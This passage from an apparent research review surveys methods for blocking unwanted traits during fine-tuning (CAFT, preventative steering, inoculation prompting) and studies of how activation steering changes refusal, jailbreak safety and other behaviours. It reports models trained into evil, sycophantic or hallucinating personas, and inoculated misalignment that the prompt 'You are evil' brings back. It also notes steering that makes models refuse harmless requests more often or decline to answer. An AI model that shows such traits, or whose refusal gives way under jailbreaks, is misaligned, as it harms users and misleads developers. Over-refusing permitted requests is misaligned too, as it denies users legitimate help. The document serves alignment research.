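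A follow-up to the CAFT paper split the method into two versions and tested each on the insecure-code task, using the two models from the original work. One version subtracted the projection in the forward pass but treated it as a constant when computing gradients, so the full gradient still reached the earlier layers. The other left the activations unchanged and projected only the gradients. In one model, the forward-only version reduced misalignment almost as much as full CAFT. In the other model, the forward-only version had no effect, and the gradient-only version recovered most of the benefit.

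So the suggestion seems to hold for only one of the two models, and the developers say they don't know what determines which effect dominates. The forward effect may help only when zero lies on the misaligned side of the model's usual activations. Checking this would only require measuring which way the projection moves the original model.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a variant that identifies the direction from the weight changes in LoRA training, without labels from a researcher. It then edits only the weight gradients, which leaves the concept in the activations, where it may still be useful for the task.

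### Adding the unwanted direction

Preventative steering adds a multiple of the unwanted trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose a single activation a starts at 0 and the training data, which display the trait, fit best when a is 3. Ordinary fine-tuning raises a to 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, a only has to rise to 1 for the total to reach 3, and it stays at 1 after the developer removes the added 2. If the developer adds 4, the total starts too high and training lowers a to −1, so the finished model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

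The method's developers ran two follow-up experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering at every layer. In the first, they taught the model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. They expected this to increase hallucination because the model previously had no basis for stating the new facts, just as it has none for stating things it makes up. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but also increased hallucination.

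Preventative steering with c = 1.25 brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100, and the model still got 79% of the new facts right. Steering the finished model away from hallucination instead took a coefficient of 2.0, and the model then got only 37% of the facts right. Steering afterward also substantially lowered MMLU scores, which preventative steering preserved. But preventative steering still lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, a loss that didn't show up in the MMLU scores.

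The second experiment used correct medical answers and answers the model had written itself, neither of which teaches a bad trait. Fine-tuning on these without steering didn't make the model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With steering, the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their starting levels to about zero, where the evil score already was. The one-number example above predicts this, because adding a trait while training on data that don't call for it makes training push the model away from that trait.

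MMLU barely changed, and the developers concluded that the method was unlikely to harm performance on clean data, at least by that measure. But the experiment also shows that preventative steering can change a model even when there is nothing to prevent. A hallucination score near zero is less welcome if the model reached it by declining to answer more often rather than by becoming more accurate.

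### Comparing steering with a prompt

Inoculation prompting does something similar by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning and removing it before the model is used. The usual explanation is that the instruction already makes the model show the trait found in the training data, so training changes the weights less to produce it.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, extend this explanation to steering. They start from a standard result for training that maximises a reward r while penalising distance from the original model:

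final probability of a response ∝ original probability × exp(r/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If responses with an unwanted trait earn more reward, the exponential contains a factor that favours the trait. A prompt or steering vector that already makes such responses more likely puts that factor into the "original probability", so training doesn't have to add it. Bhalla and colleagues tested this idea by planting traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness in 5% of the training prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Steering and inoculation prompting both reduced the traits substantially, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. Bhalla and colleagues also propose steering away from a trait during training to make the model learn more of it.

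If a prompt or vector accounts for the trait, adding it should lower the loss on data that shows the trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Shifting the Gradient* while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 examples of malicious advice. Without a defence, the trained model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil. Preventative steering at one layer with c = 2 reduced this to 33.3, and inoculation with three alternating prompts reduced it to 31.6. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and random prompts left 97%, so an arbitrary disturbance or cue isn't enough to suppress the trait.

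Before training, the average loss per token was 3.70. The inoculation prompts reduced it to 3.36, but the steering vector raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did. Weaker steering lowered the loss, which was smallest at c = 0.75. However, protection kept improving well beyond that strength, and the evil score fell from 63.3 at c = 1 to 2.8 at c = 9.

The one-number example also shows why. Increasing c has the same effect on the total as increasing a, so the loss stops falling at the value of c where training stops pushing a up and begins to push it down. In a transformer with one steered layer, the same relation holds for the sum over all steered tokens:

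change in loss per unit of c = Σₜ (gradient at token t) · v

Grant and colleagues measured training's push toward the evil trait as the cosine between the evil direction and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation. The cosine was 0.012 without a defence, −0.021 with steering, and 0.002 with inoculation. Steering at a useful strength therefore reverses the push, while inoculation nearly removes it.

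Grant and colleagues took a model that was already evil and continued training it on the same data. Compared with undefended training, steering reduced the final score by 61 points, while the three inoculation prompts reduced it by less than one. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better, but only on a model that began with a milder form of the trait.

### Is the gradient the cause?

A gradient that reverses when the defence works could still be incidental to it. To find out, Grant and colleagues manipulated the gradient directly, with no vector in the forward pass. Forcing its component along the evil direction to oppose the trait at every layer reduced the score after one pass through the data from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it to favour the trait gave a score of 97.7 even when the training data were harmless. The same manipulations along a random direction did nothing, so the sign of this component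 clearly can control whether the model learns the trait. (These are crude interventions. The amplifying version made much of the text incoherent, and both versions wrecked the model if they continued for longer.)

Removing the component entirely had little effect, with a score of 89.6. Removing it weakened preventative steering without eliminating its protection, and made no difference under inoculation. The model can evidently learn to be evil without a direct push along the evil direction, and both defences must also work in some other way.

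Simple removal failed, but the gradient-only version of CAFT prevented most of the misalignment in one of its two models. The choice of directions may explain the difference. Grant and colleagues removed one direction, found by contrasting evil and helpful answers, while CAFT removes several, chosen because ordinary fine-tuning had changed the activations along them. CAFT's developers point out that blocking gradients only helps if one knows where training would otherwise make the change, whereas preventative steering might work with any vector that produces the unwanted behaviour. No experiment has compared the two kinds of direction on the same model and data.

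### What else the defences block

A defence should let the model learn everything else in the data. Grant and colleagues tested this by rewriting the malicious answers in capital letters and measuring how much of each the model learned:

| Defence during training | Evil score (0–100) | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, c = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, c = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
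| Steering, c = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, c = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation, one prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Strong protection against the trait also kept the model from learning a harmless style with no obvious connection to evil. This is a serious drawback for a method meant to let a model learn good behaviour but not bad behaviour from the same data, and a capability test wouldn't detect it. At least for inoculation, the size of the effect depends on the training setup. With settings taken from earlier work, a model trained with a single evil prompt learned 39% as much capitalisation as one trained without a defence.

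Part of the explanation may be that the model learns the behaviour but ties it to the training set-up. When Grant and colleagues changed only the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) at test time, the remaining evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 in the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 in the inoculated model. The undefended model's score fell by less than 7 points.

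A prompt can also bring a hidden trait back. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models inoculated while learning to write insecure code behaved well by default but became misaligned when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told "You write insecure code". *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that even a prompt telling the model not to be malicious could bring out the trait. The paper proposes instead training the trait into a separate LoRA, attaching it while the model learns its task, and discarding it at the end. The basic version showed no such hidden triggers in three set-ups, but it held back more of the wanted learning than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did.

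Riché and colleagues also compared the existing methods in nine set-ups, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait in the same data. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting were better at teaching the wanted trait while limiting the unwanted one than CAFT or a penalty on changes to the model's outputs. But the ranking varied a great deal between set-ups, and the confidence intervals were too wide to establish which methods were better. Preventative steering was clearly useful when no prompt could draw the unwanted behaviour out of the model before fine-tuning. It worked in two of three such cases, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods.

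The effect of steering also depends on the type of training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that steering with an evil vector was very effective at preventing emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning. But it made the model worse at learning the narrow task, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning at all. A plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own outputs, so the vector degrades the training examples as well as the activations. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing in ordinary safe examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than a misaligned one did.

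Preventative steering also doesn't work equally well for every trait. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, one-layer steering reduced Qwen2.5-7B's hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, and it had almost no effect on a smaller Qwen model. Vectors can also affect traits they weren't made for. A strong evil vector reduced the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, while an equally strong sycophancy vector left the evil score at 81.4. This asymmetry was predictable from the gradients before any fine-tuning, so measuring them first is a way to look for some side effects that takes little compute.

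### Effects on refusal

Until late 2026, the main evidence that preventative steering was harmless came from MMLU. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also changed a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination, adding the matching vector at one layer. They increased c from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3 in steps of 0.25.

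Three benchmarks measured safety. HarmBench gives an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. StrongREJECT scores how fully the model helps with forbidden requests, and XSTest gives the share of unsafe prompts it complies with. Lower scores mean a safer model on all three.

| From c = 0 to c = 3 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination vector: HarmBench | 61.0% → 22.0% | 72.3% → 4.4% | 91.2% → 6.3% |
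| Hallucination expression at c = 3 | 94.6% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy vector: HarmBench | 8.2% → 11.9% | 20% → 14% | 48% → 48% |
| Sycophancy vector: XSTest | 8.5% → 6.5% | slight rise | 42% → 59% |
| Sycophancy expression at c = 3 | 27.9% | 59.8% | 76.4% |

Steering with the hallucination vector greatly reduced attack success in all three models but changed hallucination much less. Most of the change in safety came by c = 1.25, when hallucination expression was still above 96% in every model. StrongREJECT followed the same trend, but XSTest compliance levelled off at roughly 25–30% in the smaller Qwen and 37–43% in the larger one. In Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at c = 2.25 and then rose.

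With the sycophancy vector, the models became safer on StrongREJECT but less safe on XSTest. StrongREJECT fell from 17% to 5% in the smaller Qwen and from 67% to 61% in the larger one, while XSTest compliance rose in both. Tang and colleagues describe the sycophancy effects as small, which is fair for most of them, but the larger Qwen's 17-point rise on XSTest is substantial.

The usual checks, MMLU and coherence, would not have detected any of this. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within each series of coefficients, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly.

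Tang and colleagues say that the hallucination vector affects refusal more strongly than hallucination. That comparison is less certain than the fall in attack success, because the two scores have different scales. Fine-tuning had also pushed hallucination expression close to its maximum, where real changes may not show in the score. In addition, steering one layer is a weak defence against hallucination, as Grant and colleagues had found. In the experiment on new facts, steering every layer brought hallucination back to its original level. Nobody has measured refusal in a model where preventative steering removed most of the hallucination.

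The two traits may differ so much partly because of their training data. Without steering, HarmBench attack success was 8% in Llama after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data and 61% after fine-tuning on the hallucination data. The figures were 20% and 72% for the smaller Qwen, and 48% and 91% for the larger one. The hallucination data alone seem to have weakened refusal, as Tang and colleagues point out, and much of the apparent safety gain from steering may come from preventing that damage. They didn't run the safety benchmarks on the original models, so it is unclear whether steering kept refusal near its old level or raised it.

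The two behaviours are plausibly connected, since a model often has to withhold an answer to avoid inventing one, as it does when refusing a harmful request. If the vector partly encodes a general readiness to answer, steered training could make the model decline more requests of every kind. Testing this would require harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but the audit reports only how the models handled unsafe prompts. It also has no random-vector control, which would show whether the effect is specific to hallucination.

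Each result comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval. The HarmBench percentages that Tang and colleagues give to one decimal place all correspond to whole numbers out of 159 prompts. If the test used that many, the 46% relative rise in Llama's attack success under sycophancy steering amounts to 19 successful attacks instead of 13. The standard error from sampling the prompts would be about 3.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the 3.7-point increase, and repeating the training with another random seed could shift the result further. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the falls of 39 to 85 points under hallucination steering, but it leaves the direction of most of the sycophancy effects in doubt, and the dip and recovery in Llama's attack success may be noise. The results for the larger Qwen have a further weakness, because Tang and colleagues chose its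 layers by scaling up the positions used for the smaller one, without testing which layers worked best.

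## Measuring and predicting side effects

A developer usually discovers a side effect after making an edit, and only by running a test that can detect it. For example, MMLU scores barely reflected the changes in refusal that the audit of preventative steering found. Side effects are easiest to study by steering a model while it runs, because an experimenter can increase the steering strength one step at a time and observe what else changes.

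### Why stronger edits cost more

Steering harder usually strengthens the intended effect at first, then damages the text. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects with one model. The paper uses "preference" for a leaning towards any steered concept, such as a positive tone in a restaurant review, and "utility" for the quality of the output. Neither concerns what a model would choose, so "target" and "quality" are clearer names.

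To measure them, the researchers take a prompt with two ready-made answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

target log-odds = log( P₊ / P₋ )

quality log-odds = log( (P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋) )

With P₊ = 0.6 and P₋ = 0.2, the target log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1, and the quality log-odds are log 4, or about 1.4. The quality measure counts only the two prepared answers as valid, so a model that wrote a good review of its own would get a lower score.

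Xu and colleagues then model how both quantities change with the steering strength m:

target log-odds = (α·m + β) · D(m) + b

quality log-odds = β′ · D′(m) + b′

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

α is how far one unit of steering moves the activation along the direction the model uses for the concept, and β is the activation's position along that direction without steering. β′ is the corresponding starting value for quality, and b and b′ are constants. D(m) lies between 0 and 1 and represents how well the later layers can still process the steered activation. It is highest at m₀, the strength that brings the activation closest to those the model normally produces. A larger L delays D's decay, and a larger p makes it steeper. D′ has the same form but its own parameter values, and both functions use separate values for positive and negative m.

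D is based on the idea that activations in ordinary use occupy a small, curved region of activation space. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so strong enough steering takes it out of that region and gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

For a worked case, take α = 2, β = b = 0, β′ = 3 and b′ = −1, and let both decay functions have m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1. (These numbers are illustrative.)

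| Strength m | D(m) | Target log-odds | Target over opposite | Quality log-odds | Valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 50% | 2.0 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 83% | 1.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 83% | −0.4 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 72% | −0.8 | 31% |

Steering at strengths m = 1 and m = 4 has the same effect on the target, but strength 4 halves the chance of a valid answer. Above m = 2, steering less can improve both. For large m, the target effect varies roughly as m^(1−2p), so it falls in this example but would level off if p were one half. The curves that Xu and colleagues measured typically flattened at high strengths.

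They fitted these equations to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three datasets, covering psychopathy, power-seeking and a set of ten assorted concepts. They varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA weights and ordinary weight changes in one layer, since all three add something to the activation. The curves fit closely, with R², the share of variation a curve accounts for, between 0.83 and 0.99 for the target and at least 0.96 for quality.

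A close fit is less impressive when the target curve has as many as nine adjustable parameters. In a harder test, the curves were fitted on training prompts and applied unchanged to new ones. For steering vectors, the average R² on the target ranged from 0.53 to 0.88. For weight changes it was sometimes far below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average, and it reached −12 for the assorted concepts in Qwen. A plausible reason is that a steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, whereas a weight change adds an amount that depends on the input. The equations describe the usual shape of the trade-off well, but a developer still has to measure the curve for each edit.

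Xu and colleagues also derived a training objective from the model, called SPLIT:

loss = λ₊·ℓ₊ + λ₋·ℓ₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (ℓ₋ − ℓ₊))

Here ℓ₊ = −log P₊ and ℓ₋ = −log P₋, and λ₊, λ₋ and γ are weights. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects quality. The last term raises the target log-odds, which equal ℓ₋ − ℓ₊, until they reach the margin θ. With θ = 2, the penalty is 0.5γ when the target log-odds are 1.5 and zero when they are 2.5.

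On the assorted concepts, SPLIT expressed the target more strongly than the other methods for all three kinds of edit in both models. On a score that also counted fluency and relevance, it led in four of the six comparisons, but some of those leads were about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2, which means little with 80 test prompts per model.

The quality equation has no term for steering's direct effect, because Xu and colleagues assume the steering direction is nearly perpendicular to the quality direction. The model therefore covers general damage from strong edits, but not a weak edit that changes another behaviour while leaving the text fluent.

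### Damage that standard tests miss

The usual tests can miss general damage. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, and had another model score the coherence of the answers. Strong steering in either direction lowered coherence, but coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when steering amplified a persona than when it suppressed one.

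MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. One likely reason is that an exam question needs only a short answer, while in a long answer each odd word makes the next one more likely to go wrong. Scores on a test of instruction following declined, but only after coherence had. In Qwen, perplexity worsened about equally whether a persona was amplified or suppressed, so it didn't show the difference between the two.

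Safety tests can miss side effects in a similar way. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) studied steering that stops models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Besides success at this task, the paper tested whether the steered model kept its general abilities, still refused harmful requests, and still refused them inside jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training.

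The study compared five steering methods on four models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The training examples for steering included refusals of harmful requests, so the methods had some guidance on what to preserve. Safety here is the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer. The ranges cover the five methods.

| Model | Safety on plain harmful requests | Change after steering | Safety under jailbreaks | Change after steering |
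|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 points | 55% | −30 to −19 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 points | 60% | −18 to −5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 points | 92% | −15 to −8 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 points | 60% | −16 to −10 points |

Fluency and exam scores mostly held up too, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would have judged most of these edits safe.

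Part of the contrast may come from the different rates of safe responses at which the two tests start. Lowering the log-odds of a safe response by 1 reduces a 97% rate to 92%, but a 55% rate to 31%. The changes in Llama-3.1-8B roughly fit the same log-odds shift on both tests, which would make the jailbreak test a more sensitive measure of the same loss. A single shift can't explain the results for Gemma-2-2B, which became slightly safer on plain requests and less safe under jailbreaks.

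Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that jailbreaks make the model represent a harmful request as if it were harmless. When they plotted Qwen's activations on the two directions of greatest variation, jailbroken requests lay close to harmless ones. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then also make it more willing to answer jailbroken ones. The plot shows only two dimensions of one layer, but the explanation also fits their second task, in which they steered models to trust the documents supplied with a question. The steered models were more easily misled by irrelevant documents, although they still answered well without a document.

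### How one behaviour affects others

Goyal and Daumé steered refusal itself, so an effect on safety was likely. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered behaviours with no obvious link to refusal, such as sycophancy, openness and coordination with other AIs. They built a vector for each behaviour by contrasting a model's activations on opposite answers to multiple-choice questions. They then added each vector at several strengths in six models, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how many of 100 harmful requests got a harmful answer.

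Without jailbreaks, the rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points, with exceptions such as Qwen 14B, where steering towards a form of self-awareness raised it from 4% to 42%. Simple jailbreaks made the effects larger. Across all behaviours and models, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points and lowered it by up to 50.

Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models more compliant, as the names of those behaviours suggest. But steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse harmful requests more often, which a developer would not have predicted from the names. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so its better safety score is partly due to a general tendency to refuse.

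Refusal is only one of the behaviours that an edit might change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 at once, from concision and initiative to the detection of harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had working steering vectors for 52, 52 and 47 of them. For each vector, they did the following:

1. They found the range of strengths at which the text stayed intact, and picked five evenly spaced values.
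2. They generated four answers at each value for each of 96 prompts, which covered ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.
3. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.
4. They fitted a straight line to each behaviour's score against steering strength, and averaged the slopes over the prompts.

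Each entry in the resulting table gives the effect of steering one behaviour on another. Between 33% and 50% of these effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, so simply disturbing the model can't account for these effects.

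A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each model's table of side effects. It ranged from terse answers to fuller, more proactive ones. Many vectors therefore share a side effect on how much the model elaborates, whatever else they do. Response length alone explained at most 19% of the effects.

All of these figures depend on the model that scored the answers. A second model's scores closely matched the first's, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but people who rated answers without knowing how they had been steered reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours. Given the random-vector control, the evidence for widespread side effects is fairly strong, but the labels given to those effects are less reliable.

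### Forecasting a side effect

Building such a table took about 128,000 steered answers per model. Ong and colleagues tried to predict its entries from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers, without steering the model. They used these answers to train two things. The first is a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour j, which predicts its score from activations at a later layer. The second is a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the activation at the layer where steering would occur. For a steering vector vᵢ, the forecast is

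predicted effect of i on j = (W·vᵢ) · rⱼ

A positive value means that steering should strengthen behaviour j, and a negative value means that it should weaken it.

Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and the probe for another behaviour is (0, 1). The two are perpendicular, so comparing them directly predicts no side effect. But if the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (1, −0.6), the predicted effect is −0.6, meaning the other behaviour should weaken.

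Ong and colleagues tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured effects they had held out. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. That is useful, but the method still got the sign wrong in more than a fifth of these cases.

The forecasts were less accurate at ranking a vector's side effects from most strengthened to most weakened. The rank correlation between forecast and measurement was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between repeated measurements. These figures exclude the 21 to 30 behaviours, out of 67, that the probes couldn't read reliably. Replacing W with the shift observed after steering hardly improved the correlations, so most of the error seems to come from the probes.

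The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour is measured, because some behaviours change easily whatever a developer steers. Each behaviour's average sensitivity was a better guide to the largest effects than the forecasts were, but measuring it requires earlier steering experiments. A practical approach would be to measure sensitivity once for a model, then use the forecasts to guess the direction of change for each new vector. This could help a developer decide which tests to run first, but it wouldn't justify skipping any.

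### Does similarity between directions predict interference?

A quicker check is to compute the cosine similarity between a new steering vector and the direction for a behaviour that should stay the same. Li and colleagues found strong evidence that this works for refusal. They computed each model's refusal direction from the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then compared each steering vector's similarity to that direction with its effect on the rate of harmful answers under one kind of jailbreak, chosen because it gave the clearest results. Similarity accounted for between 85% and 91% of the variation in five of the six models, but had no predictive value in the smallest. In Qwen 14B, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would be expected to raise the rate of harmful answers by about 18 points more per unit of steering than one with a similarity of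 zero.

Ong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across all their behaviours, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction was not positively correlated with the measured effect on refusal.

A measure of similarity can't be enough to predict side effects, because the similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, while steering towards A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

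Asymmetry can't explain the disagreement about refusal, because both groups looked at effects on refusal in only one direction. The choice of model probably can't either, since both studies include Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts are a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues used only harmful requests, often with jailbreaks, so the models were often close to the line between refusing and answering. Only 16 of Ong and colleagues' 96 prompts were borderline, and some of those were harmless, so refusal had less room to vary. The samples also differ in size. The statistics that Li and colleagues report for their smallest model imply about nine vectors, few enough for two or three extreme ones to produce a strong correlation. Testing the 47 Qwen vectors from the larger study on Li and colleagues' requests would resolve much of the uncertainty about why the results differ.

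To test whether overlap caused the interference, Li and colleagues made each steering vector perpendicular to the refusal direction by subtracting the part that lay along it, then steered again. The effect on harmful answers typically fell by only 15% to 25%. In Qwen 14B, under the jailbreak with the clearest results, the average change dropped from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods makes a similar correction by using a direction for unnecessary refusal that is perpendicular to the direction for justified refusal. It still reduced safety under jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points. Ong and colleagues also cite Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), who found that making steering vectors for personality traits perpendicular to each other did not eliminate interference between them.

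Similarity to the refusal direction predicted most of the differences between vectors, yet removing the similar part changed little. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, and vectors that overlap with the main one may tend to overlap with the others too. Later layers may also turn a perpendicular change back into one that affects refusal, as in the example with (1, −0.6). High similarity to a direction that matters is therefore a good reason to test an edit further, but an edit with low similarity may still have side effects.

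### Setting a limit on lost performance

Since side effects are hard to rule out, a developer can decide beforehand how much loss to accept. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, treat steering as a constrained control problem and report each method's success beside its cost to the underlying task. In its simplest form, such a problem is

maximise target gain(c) subject to lost task performance(c) ≤ ε

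where c is the steering strength and ε is the largest acceptable loss. In the worked case above, a developer who needed valid answers at least 80% of the time would stop at m = 1, even though the target effect peaks at m = 2.

The choice of limit can change which method wins. One of the benchmark's tasks is to shorten a model's mathematical reasoning without making its answers worse. Cai and colleagues compared several kinds of steering with a plain instruction to be brief. Applying two different limits to their results gives these winners:

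| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without steering | 80.6% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Best method that loses at most 2 points | Steering, 3.2% shorter | Steering, 3.0% shorter | Steering, 2.3% shorter |
| Best method that loses at most 5 points | Instruction, 41.5% shorter | Instruction, 29.6% shorter | Instruction, 38.4% shorter |

Under the strict 2-point limit, steering comes out ahead because it changes almost nothing. Without the limit, a developer might have considered the steering vector that shortened Llama's reasoning by 22.8% but cut accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. The test can't support a limit much below 2 points, because the standard error of an accuracy score on 500 problems is roughly 2 points.

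Prompting also worked well when the target was a simple constraint on the response, such as writing in lowercase or ending with a question. An instruction succeeded in 90% to 96% of cases, compared with 28% to 39% for the best steering method. Cai and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each steering method using the same questions they used for scoring, which should have favoured steering.

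The measure of task performance has to cover the whole task, because a limit based only on the first decision can favour the worse method. With Qwen3-8B, one steering method made the right first decision about using a software tool slightly more often than prompting did (42.0% against 40.5%). But when the user then supplied the missing information or tool, the steered model completed both steps in 16.3% of cases, compared with 24.5% for prompting.

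A limit that holds on one set of problems may not hold on another. Cai and colleagues derived vectors for better reasoning from one collection of mathematics problems and applied them unchanged to two competitions. In Qwen, all five steering methods raised accuracy on held-out problems from the original collection, but none raised it on the first competition. One method raised accuracy on the second from 10% to 27%. The percentages imply that the competitions had only 40 and 30 problems, respectively, so this gain was five problems. The results mainly show that success on the original collection does not reliably predict success on problems from elsewhere.

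More generally, a constraint protects only the behaviors it measures. Goyal and Daumé chose their steering strengths to balance answering harmless requests against refusing harmful ones. They did not factor in safety under jailbreaks, and steering reduced it.

### Editing a few attention heads

Another response to side effects is to make the edit smaller. Izawa and colleagues suspect that adding a vector to the residual stream also amplifies material unrelated to the persona, so they looked for where the persona first appears.

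They first computed a persona vector at every layer, again as a difference between average activations. In both models, the vector's direction shifted abruptly at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then stayed nearly constant. Steering the output of that layer strongly increased the persona, while steering other layers' output increased it much less.

An attention layer's output is the sum of what its heads write, so the researchers could score each head's contribution:

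score of a head = (head's persona difference) · (whole layer's persona difference)

If the whole layer's difference is (4, 1), a head that contributes (3, 0) scores 12, and one that contributes (0, 1) scores 1. Three heads in each model scored far higher than the rest, and they were the same three for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues report that steering only these heads controls the persona with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream. They plotted persona strength against coherence for both methods, which makes the comparison fair because any edit can preserve coherence if it is weak enough.

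How the heads are chosen seems to matter a great deal. One method in *RealControlBench* also edits a small set of heads, but it picks those whose activations best distinguish examples with the target instruction from examples without it. In Qwen3-8B, between 643 and 745 of the 1,152 heads made this distinction perfectly, depending on the instruction, so the ranking could not identify which 48 to edit. The edited model followed the instructions 3.2% of the time, the same as the unedited one. Izawa and colleagues instead chose heads by how much they contributed to the persona, then confirmed the choice by steering them.

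The three heads mainly affect style, and none of these studies gave the steered models a choice between tasks. Preferences may be harder to localise than style, because the earlier ablation and head-level experiments on Gemma models are consistent with choices that depend on several directions or heads. Editing only three heads might then keep the model's output coherent but leave its choices largely unchanged.
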